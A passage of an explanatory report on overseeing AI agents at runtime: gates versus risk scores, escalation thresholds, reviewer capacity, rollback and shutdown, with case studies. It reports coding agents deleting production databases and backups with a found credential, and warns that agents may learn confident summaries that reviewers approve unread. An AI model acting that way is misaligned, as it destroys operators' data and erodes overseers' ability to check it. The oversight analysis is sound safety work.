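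Lavi also concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee the required conditions unless the score becomes a set of hard constraints. Zabolotnii works out exactly when this happens. The score and the gates agree on every case if and only if

0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight

The result requires that all weights are positive, that each signal is either 0 or 1, and that both rules use the same detectors. For each signal, there must also be a case in which it is the only one present. If no signal is present, both rules permit the action. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one signal makes both rules refuse the action. If the threshold is higher than some weight, an action with only that signal passes the score but fails the gates.

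In the insurance example, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower. Any single sign would then be enough for a refusal, so the summed score would be equivalent to a set of gates. The result does not cover signals that are probabilities. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off for each gate based on a probability.

Gates and scores can also work together. Under the European Commission's regulation, a provider can treat a payment as low-risk and skip the usual customer authentication only if its fraud rate and the payment amount are within set limits and it has found none of six warning signs, such as malware. The provider must also calculate a risk score for the payment, but a good score cannot make up for an amount above the limit.

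### Tests of the Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a programming agent proposes to change a file. Half of the changes were harmless. A correct rule would block 63 of the others, such as writing outside the permitted folder, and send the remaining 24, such as switching off a test, to a person.

With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score admitted 56 of the 63 actions that should have been blocked and all 24 that needed review. The gates admitted none of the 63, but at first they admitted 7 of the 24. After Zabolotnii improved the gates, they admitted none of the 87 actions in the two groups, but these were the same cases that had exposed the gaps.

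Once Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, with a threshold of 0.05, it also made the same decision as the gates in every case, including two wrong refusals of harmless changes. Of 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, 30 matched the gates completely. The original result is therefore evidence against that vendor's settings, and a company that uses a score should check the threshold against the smallest weight.

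Zabolotnii next had OpenAI's Codex write 124 new cases from the policy and a description of the gates, without seeing the gates' code or the earlier cases. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 actions they should have stopped, and the tuned score admitted the same 35. Nineteen of these are debatable, since two resulted from a fault in the test setup, eleven contained placeholder passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six weakened tests in ways the gates were not meant to detect. That leaves 16 misses out of 62, or about 26%. They include settings that silently prevent tests from running and real credentials inside database addresses.

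### Why a missing detector defeats every rule

A decision rule sees only what the detectors report. Write m(a) for the full list of detector results for action *a*, and f for the rule that turns this list into a decision. If a harmful action *h* and a harmless action *b* produce the same results, then

m(h) = m(b), and therefore f(m(h)) = f(m(b))

If two actions produce the same detector results, a rule must permit both or refuse both, whether it uses gates, a score or anything else. For example, if no detector recognises a password inside a database address, the file containing it looks the same to the rule as a clean file. The rule can stop that file only by stopping every file that raises no warning. Better detectors therefore help more than a better formula, once the formula prevents a good result from cancelling a bad one.

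Detectors also need to account for time. In 18 further scripted sequences, the full contract made the intended decision every time, while gates that looked only at current values did so in 12. Without memory, these gates made errors such as accepting an approval given before the facts changed. In another 72 attempted actions, a conventional system with the same memory and checks did exactly as well as the contract. A company can therefore get the benefit without adopting the contract format.

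### Do strict gates block too much useful work?

When a single failed gate stops an action, each added gate can also block an action that should go ahead. For example, Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" alert, designed to make it hard for clinicians to order the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. After 57.2% of these alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But a review board stopped the trial after six months because the alert had delayed a drug that four patients needed. None of them was harmed by the delay.

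Weaker warnings can be too easy to dismiss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of these overrides were probably right, since many such alerts are clinically irrelevant, but a warning that people usually dismiss provides little protection.

Zabolotnii concedes that strict gates can delay care or deny people a service, and the tests did not measure either effect. In the insurance replay, rechecking nearly tripled the escalations, although it held only one clean case unnecessarily.

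An agent can sometimes continue its task after a refusal, however. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish software to a live system while three of the stronger models were preparing to do so. After the service refused, the agents followed their instructions and published to a separately approved staging system in 11 of 12 runs. Anthropic reports that business users of Claude Code's automatic check submit about 25% more code changes than those who approve actions by hand. But users who choose the feature may already be more active, and the figure does not compare automatic checks with having no checks. The objection is therefore strongest where the agent has no permitted alternative and waiting does harm.

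Companies can reduce unnecessary holds by making gates depend only on facts that matter to the decision. The unnecessary hold in the insurance replay happened because an amount changed, even though it stayed within the same limit. If the original approval covered any amount below $5,000, the insurer could tie the allowance to that limit instead of the exact figure, provided the agent then pays the new amount. *Matoi* (2026) examines when a system can reuse an earlier analysis of an action's consequences while still checking again whether anyone has withdrawn permission.

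The company should also decide what happens after each failure. If a medication list is out of date, the system can refresh it and try again. If a European payment fails the low-risk test, the system asks the customer to authenticate it. If an AI system's drug order fails a gate and the patient needs treatment now, the order should go at once to a clinician with the authority to override the gate.

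## Escalation to a person: triggers, time and reviewer capacity

When an AI system escalates an action, the action waits until a person decides. Companies also involve people through alerts, vetoes and audits, and the difference becomes clear when nobody responds. Suppose an insurer's agent prepares a payment of $7,200:

| Arrangement | What the person does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Learns that the agent is paying | The money goes out |
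| Veto | Can stop the payment within ten minutes | The money goes out after ten minutes |
| Escalation | Decides whether to pay | The money stays where it is |
| Later audit | Examines the payment next month | The money has gone and any error stays hidden |

Software may label a message an "escalation" even when it is sent only after the action. Kang and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent wrongly revokes a whole organisation's credentials and contacts a person only afterwards. They count this as a failure of human oversight, since the message was in effect an alert.

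Escalation to a person is only one of several ways to handle a doubtful action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists it alongside five other interventions: pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions, changing the details of the action, deferring it until a condition holds, and rolling it back. If the only problem is an old seat price, the system should fetch the current price without involving the employee.

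### What should trigger an escalation

Five kinds of event are good reasons to call a person. For the firewall agent they might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | What the analyst needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The system leaves its boundary | An attack begins during maintenance | The maintenance schedule |
| Uncertainty | The agent puts the chance of an attack at only 70% | The login records |
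| An irreversible effect | The proposed response would delete an account that has no backup | What the deletion would destroy |
| Conflicting evidence | The logins look like an attack, but the address belongs to a partner | A way to reach the partner |
| Monitor failure | The counter of the day's blocks stops working | A count from another source |

The last column matters because an analyst who sees only the agent's own summary has little basis for disagreeing with it. Kang and colleagues recommend that the screen show the affected equipment, the status of the boundary, the agent's uncertainty, the consequences of the action and whether anyone can roll it back.

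A company should not rely on an agent's uncertainty alone to trigger escalation. An agent that mistakes a file migration for ransomware may be very confident, and then only a trigger that ignores its confidence, such as one that fires when the change calendar is missing, will stop it. The system should refuse any action that the grant forbids outright rather than send it to a reviewer, because every request gives a tired person another chance to approve it by mistake.

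### When asking is worth the cost

For uncertainty, the company can calculate a threshold. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *h* the cost of an error and *p* the chance that this action is wrong. Acting without asking costs p × h on average. If the reviewer is always right, asking costs only *r*, so the system should escalate when

p × h > r, and therefore when p > r / h

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $1,000, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An action with a 0.3% chance of error has an expected cost of $3, which is less than the cost of the review. At 2%, the expected cost is $20, which is more than the cost of the review. If waiting for the review also costs the customer $10, the threshold rises to 15/1,000, or 1.5%.

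The rule depends on each action's chance of error, and an average can hide where the errors are. Suppose an agent is wrong in 0.4% of its actions, below the 0.5% threshold, but all the errors fall in one tenth of the actions. The error rate in that tenth is 4%, eight times the threshold, so the company should review those actions and let the others run.

As with risk scores, the calculation doesn't override a limit on authority, such as the $5,000 limit on claims.

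### Reviewers make mistakes too

Now suppose the reviewer catches only a share *c* of the errors, and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the correct actions at a cost of *k* each. Escalation is worthwhile when

p × c × h > r + (1 − p) × f × k

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct action raises the threshold from 0.5% to 0.625%. If the same reviewer also rejects 5% of correct actions, and each of those rejections costs $50, the threshold rises to about 0.93%.

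Much worse reviewers are realistic. In the Anthropic study described earlier, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. For an action with a 2% chance of error, and ignoring wrong rejections, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | $20.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches every error | $5.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 80% | $9.00 |
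| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $22.28 |

With the weakest reviewer, asking costs more than letting the agent act alone. But if the action is worth only $10 to the company, skipping it costs less than either. Poor review is therefore a reason to improve the review or withdraw the action, not to let the agent act alone.

Even a good average can mislead, because reviewers may miss exactly the cases that the AI gets wrong. Ghanem borrows a formula for this from research on software faults:

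share of actions with an undetected error = (AI's error rate × reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the AI and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The AI is wrong in 1% of the easy cases and 9% of the hard ones, or 5% on average. The reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy cases and 70% in hard ones, or 40% on average. Multiplying the averages gives an undetected error in 2% of actions, but the true figure is 3.2%. Ghanem adds that a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which increases the overlap.

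A reviewer can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

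Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the car had correctly stopped before the escalation led it to pass. Driverless-car companies have said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the school bus incident as a reason to doubt this. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. A precaution that would add little work is to require a second opinion whenever an answer would release the system from a safe stop but conflicts with the system's sensor data.

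### A router that executes, asks or refuses

Many of the learned monitors described earlier classify actions only as safe or unsafe, so they have no separate category for an action that is harmless for one user and unwanted by another. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to choose between executing the action, asking a person, and refusing.

The researchers ran agents on nine real programs, including a password manager, a health-records system and a team chat, all filled with invented data. These runs and cases from existing tests gave 9,203 recorded steps. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Some steps came with a note about the user, such as that they wanted to confirm anything irreversible, and the note could change the correct label.

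The model gives each answer a probability. If "refuse" has the highest, the system refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

execute if P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)) ≥ τ, and otherwise ask

Raising the threshold τ produces more questions and gives the agent less freedom. Changing τ cannot overturn a refusal. The value of τ that minimised the two kinds of routing error was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, so one model can serve both with different thresholds and no retraining.

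| Result | Familiar programs | Email program left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Correct answers by Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Refused when it should have refused | 92.7% | 93.6% |

Part of the 18-point gap in the first column exists because the router was trained for this particular test, while Claude had no training on these labels. Newer models have also replaced Opus 4.7. On the unfamiliar email program, the lead shrinks to less than five points and the router asks about three times as many needless questions. The result on users' notes is more persuasive, because a router has to take account of what each user wants in order to ask the right people the right questions. When Chen and colleagues added a note that changed the right answer,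 the router's accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%, while Claude's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

The test also contains far more doubtful actions than ordinary work does. Only 38% of its steps were ones the agent should simply have carried out. When most actions are routine, even a low rate of needless questions can overload reviewers. Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day, of which 9,800 are routine and 200 need a person. At an error rate of 5.1%, the router would send reviewers about 500 routine actions, more than twice the number that need them, and let about ten of the 200 through.

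### How many requests can reviewers handle?

If the router made no mistakes, the company would escalate 2% of its 10,000 daily actions. At six minutes each, the reviewers need

10,000 × 0.02 × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

Three reviewers working eight hours each provide 24 hours, which leaves a little slack. If the rate doubles to 4%, the 400 requests would take 40 hours to answer. The reviewers can answer 240 of them, and the other 160 are still waiting at the end of the day. Even at 2%, the router's needless questions would raise the load to about 69 hours, which would take nine reviewers.

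Daily totals also don't show peaks. If 100 of the day's 200 requests arrive within an hour, three reviewers clear 30 of them in that hour, and the last request waits more than two hours even if nothing else comes in. Reviewers under this pressure may approve faster, which lowers the catch rate when the company depends on it most. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a stream of alerts can overload operators, who then respond late or misread what they see.

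Peaks in escalation are likely because requests often share a cause. If the change calendar breaks, every proposed isolation goes to a person at once, because missing information puts an action outside the boundary. That rule is still right, but the company has to plan for the day the calendar fails, and the escalation rate on an average day is of little use for that planning.

### The San Francisco power cut

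On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes what followed.

The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all the stops involved traffic lights, since the outage also caused ordinary congestion.

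The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. SFCTA also says over 1,500 cars stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, because only 829 cars were in the area. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders. A state law set a 30-second limit on such waits from July 2026.

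The cars mostly coped, crossing more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. This seems right, since each request was a reasonable precaution but together the requests blocked streets.

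Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If one in ten of the 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, the 83 requests would have exceeded what those workers could handle at once. The connection is fast, with a typical one-way delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds. The longer delays come from waiting for a free worker and from the time that worker takes to think.

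Waymo says it has improved staffing for major incidents, but its more interesting fix reduces the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there the reason for the dark traffic lights. One decision by a person then replaces hundreds of identical ones. A wrong decision, however, affects every car in the region, so marking a region deserves more care than a single confirmation. Waymo has also added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark lights. Such an alarm could have warned the company near the start of the surge, almost an hour before it suspended the service.

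Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear a jam. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

Other companies' reviewer capacity is hard to judge from outside. Senator Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. Without that figure, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation from the example of three reviewers and 200 requests for these companies, and capacity during a blackout is even harder to assess.

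### Reaching a qualified person in time

Kang and colleagues propose a number that a company can track, the probability that a qualified person could override the system before it is too late:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O, given control state s and time t]

Here τ_O is the time allowed for the override. The company estimates the probability from records of how fast people acknowledged requests, tests of the override channel, and proof of who was on call. Suppose a qualified analyst is on duty 95% of the time, the override channel works 99% of the time, and an analyst who receives the request understands it and acts within five minutes in 90% of cases. If these are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 85%. If a qualified analyst is available only half the time at night, the probability at night falls to about 45%. The agent is then much less well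 supervised at night with the same permissions, so the company could restrict the grant to working hours.

Kang and colleagues argue that "a dashboard is not oversight" unless someone can both understand the action and override it in time. In their proposed audit, the system passes if 95% of overrides come within the allowed time. The company should count unanswered requests as failures, because otherwise this figure would leave out the slowest cases.

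Kang and colleagues have not measured the probability in a working security centre. The probability also doesn't account for whether the person decides correctly. If an analyst can respond in time in 85% of cases and catches 80% of the errors in those cases, the company can expect to stop only about 68% of all errors.

An unanswered request must never count as approval. Tallam's design also follows this rule, letting an action proceed only if every relevant control affirmatively clears it. If silence counted as consent, the agent would have the most freedom when reviewers were overloaded or asleep, and an attacker could obtain approval by flooding them with requests. Each request therefore needs a deadline. If the deadline passes without an answer, the request goes to a deputy or lapses, and the system moves to a holding state that the company chose beforehand.

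Waiting for an answer can do harm. If ransomware is spreading and the analyst doesn't pick up the phone, the company could lose its whole network because the agent refuses to act. The company can prepare by authorizing the agent in advance to isolate one computer for an hour if nobody answers within five minutes. The agent then acts on that authorization rather than treating a missed call as consent. The rule against silent approval is necessary, but it doesn't make waiting safe. Waymo's cars obeyed it and still blocked an ambulance.

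### Do agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

Everything so far treats the reviewer's ability as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it declines with use, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can examine them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do.
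2. Most requests are harmless, so approval becomes a habit.
3. People who hand their work to the agent get less practice at the work itself, and lose the knowledge they would need to notice a mistake.
4. The cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones, for which the person is now least prepared.

The fourth step is an observation about automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that, with AI, careless approval can make the next model harder to oversee. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve without reading.

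The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. This supports the second step, but a decline within a single session reflects attention more than lost skill. For the third step, Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of declining skills in several fields, developers' accounts of their own work, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay, though, is rather different from reviewing a payment. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which maps the risks of AI agents at work, classifies 1,420 of its scenarios (17%) as cases where people stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. This shows that the risk is easy to foresee in many jobs, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

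Some object that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but people might still adapt, for example by learning to give agents smaller tasks. Better explanations, which others expect to solve the problem, help only if they are correct and the reviewer reads them, and a fluent wrong one can make the reviewer more trusting. The long-term loss of skill is plausible but not yet well measured. A company can measure its own reviewers, so it doesn't have to settle the matter before it acts.

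### Keeping reviewers independent and alert

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies, of which three fit escalation especially well. They do not test them together on people who supervise agents.

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. The company also gets a record of how often the two differ. But if this lengthens each review from six minutes to eight, three reviewers can handle only 180 requests a day instead of 240, and the company in the example receives 200. It would need a fourth reviewer or have to reserve the method for the most serious requests.

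Planted errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. The company slips a known mistake into the queue, makes sure it cannot take effect, and sees whether anyone rejects it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. A few tests are not enough to estimate one reviewer's miss rate precisely. If a reviewer misses 2 of 20, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%.

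Planted errors are also often easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem proposes comparing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors with the miss rate on errors planted independently. In the example with easy and hard cases, the reviewer misses 64% of the AI's own errors but only 40% of errors spread evenly over all the cases, so a company that relied on planted errors alone would think its reviewers much better than they are. The ratio of the two rates is 1.6, where 1 would mean that the reviewer and the AI fail independently.

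Finding the AI's own errors requires an audit, in which someone else re-examines a random sample of past decisions. The sample should include actions the system never escalated, so that the audit can find those it should have. An audit comes too late to stop the actions it examines, but it can show that the threshold is wrong or that reviewers are approving by reflex. Another warning sign is a fall in review time while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start adjusting their work to improve the numbers.

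Incentives can undermine escalation, so someone whose bonus depends on the number of claims paid should not decide whether the agent may pay them. Reviewers also need regular practice doing the work without AI, or eventually nobody in the company will be able to judge the agent's work.

### Responsibility in a team of agents

When several agents work together, each may leave it to another to raise a problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that such teams can also fail because one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or because the other doesn't ask for it.

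One possible remedy is to give a single agent the explicit duty to call a person. The other triggers should stay in place, because that agent can fail. The request should go to a named person with a named deputy, because people who share an inbox can each leave it to someone else too.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary of the Act, oversight measures include, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override, and overseers need competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output,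 and disregard, override or reverse that output.

The Act neither forbids fully automated operation nor requires approval of each action. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for including little on whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. A company could give its three reviewers every ability on the list and still leave 160 requests unanswered each day.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Companies that deploy agents before then have time to measure their override times and their reviewers' miss rates.

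## Safe states, rollback and shutdown

The company has to prepare for cases where an AI system cannot continue as planned because a gate refuses an action, a monitor crashes or a reviewer does not answer. When a gate refuses an action, that action has not happened, but earlier steps of the task may already have changed something. When a monitor crashes, the system may have acted unobserved, so someone has to check what it did. When a reviewer does not answer, the system has to wait, perhaps for hours, without doing much harm.

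An insurer whose agent handles claims could prepare four responses:

| Response | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe state*: a condition the system can hold at acceptable risk | The agent keeps accepting claims but sends no money | Customers wait |
| *Rollback*: undoing an action's effects and restoring the earlier state | The insurer restores a claim file that the agent overwrote | Notes that staff added since then may be lost |
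| *Compensation*: a second action that offsets the first | The insurer deducts an overpayment from the customer's next payment | The insurer is short of the money until then |
| *Shutdown*: stopping the agent and ending its access | Staff stop the agent and cancel its login to the payment system | Half-finished tasks, and payments already sent |

In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, an engineer declares beforehand, without input from the agent, whether each action is reversible, compensable or irreversible. This declaration determines how strictly the system controls the action, so the same doubt can lead only to closer monitoring if the action is reversible but to referral to a person if it is irreversible.

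### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep working

If the claims agent stops at noon, little goes wrong before the evening. An insulin pump cannot simply switch off, but it can return to a fixed rate that a doctor has set. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can stop acting without unacceptable harm, and *fail-operational* if some part of it has to keep working after a fault. The firewall agent is fail-operational, because its blocks expire within an hour and a password attack could then resume. Its backup, the plain limit on login attempts, therefore has to keep running.

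A car in traffic needs several fallbacks, because the best one depends on what the car can still do. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, used five levels, which appear in a filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator:

| Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Minor fault that needs service | Keep driving until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
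| Fault that puts its driving at risk | Pull over |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

A safe state is also safe only for a limited time. Customers can wait a day for a claim payment but perhaps not a month, so the company should set a limit on the wait and decide who takes over when that limit is reached.

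### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which in automated driving means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this condition need not carry the least risk, despite its name. The car had already stopped, and moving to a supposedly safer place made the injuries worse.

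The filing includes an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise's software was designed to respond according to the type of collision. It had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is meant to end, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this.

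The car stopped the manoeuvre because of a much simpler signal. The trapped pedestrian was making one wheel turn differently from the others, which the car treated as a fault. Without that signal, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The collision shows that a fallback can do harm, not that a car should always stay where it is. In this case the car should have stayed put, and emergency crews later asked Cruise's remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. But during the San Francisco power cut, stationary Waymo cars delayed an ambulance. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have influenced the decision to make the car move so soon.

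Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5% at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and about 39% at one per 10 million. A single collision is not enough to determine the rate, but it makes the optimistic end of the range less plausible.

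### A fallback needs its own boundary

Pulling over after a collision is an action class like any other, so it needs boundary conditions. Koopman proposes that the car should not move until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it. The car should also wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian, so waiting even ten seconds before moving might have prevented the dragging. But remote staff can be wrong, as in the school bus incident, so their answer should not be the only condition.

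If Cruise had allowed a pull-over only when the car was not in the outermost lane and had not hit anything that could be a person, the second condition would have kept the car still, because its collision software treated every object except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. The lane condition would not have helped, because the map was wrong.

According to Exponent, the root cause of the movement was that the car mistook the collision for a side impact. Cruise corrected this error with a software change that would have kept the car still in this case. Koopman's conditions would also protect against errors that nobody has found yet, but they would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor collisions.

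A fallback should also depend as little as possible on whatever has just failed. The car decided to pull over based on the same tracking data that had lost the pedestrian, whereas its wheel speed was independent evidence that something was wrong.

If every fallback works only under certain conditions, the system needs another fallback for when those conditions don't hold. The last one has to work with hardly any information, as when a car brakes to a stop and switches on its hazard lights. Even this can be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, so some risk always remains.

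### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the software that sends customers' share orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, drawn from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers in Knight's router and missed the eighth. On that server, the day's orders activated an old function that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over four million trades. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

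The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls:

- Nothing adequately compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.
- No firm-wide capital limit automatically blocked new orders.
- The main risk display gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know them.
- Technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

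Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but no rule told them to disconnect first and look for the cause later. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. At the average pace of that morning, the positions grew by about $148 million a minute, so they would have reached the limit in under a second. An automatic stop at that point would have acted much sooner than staff did.

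Stopping the router, which handled about 1% of US trading in listed shares, would have delayed customers' orders. But each minute it kept running cost Knight about $10 million on average, so stopping it early was clearly the better choice.

Knight also tried a rollback, which made the problem worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but incoming orders still carried the setting meant for that code. The setting now activated the old function on those servers too. A rollback therefore also needs a boundary, including a check that the earlier version can handle current inputs.

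Even a perfect shutdown would not have undone the trades already made. Knight would still have needed a plan for selling or buying back the shares.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

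Abdelwahab gives a first-hand account on Railway's blog. The agent found a long-lived access token, a stored credential, on disk and sent the deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the programming interface deleted it immediately. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, also published an account, which TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* summarises. Together they show which recovery conditions failed:

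| Recovery condition | What happened at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Separate environments | Failed: the agent was working in a test environment, but the token also gave access to production |
| Protected backups | Failed: the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both |
| Tested restore | A rehearsal that began with the loss of the whole volume would have exposed the problem with the backups |

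The deletion turned out to be reversible, but only because Railway, the provider, later recovered data that PocketOS could not recover itself. A company should not count on its provider to recover data when it rates an action.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, whichever route the command takes. This is a better safeguard than a confirmation button on the website, because an agent may never use the website. But the delay helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff don't discover it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data are gone.

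In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes a similar accident, in which a command run by Claude Code wiped the production systems of the online course platform he runs. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that the agent also deleted backups, although Grigorev eventually restored the database. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the first mistake was to save money by sharing part of the platform's network with a second project. Separate environments would have cost more but limited what a mistaken command could reach.

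### Rehearsed rollback and two ways to halt

Kang and colleagues set recovery requirements that an auditor can check. Every reversible action needs a rehearsed rollback, with written instructions covering the access it requires, the order of the steps and how to confirm that it worked. Every high-impact action needs a documented fallback that keeps the remaining risk as low as possible.

The company also sets a time limit for the rollback. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until a new rehearsal succeeds. Suppose the firewall agent's blocks must be removable within two minutes, but a rehearsal takes five because the analyst on duty lacks the right password. The agent can then only propose blocks until the company has fixed the problem and repeated the rehearsal successfully. The company has a reason to keep rehearsing, because it loses the benefit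 of automation if it stops.

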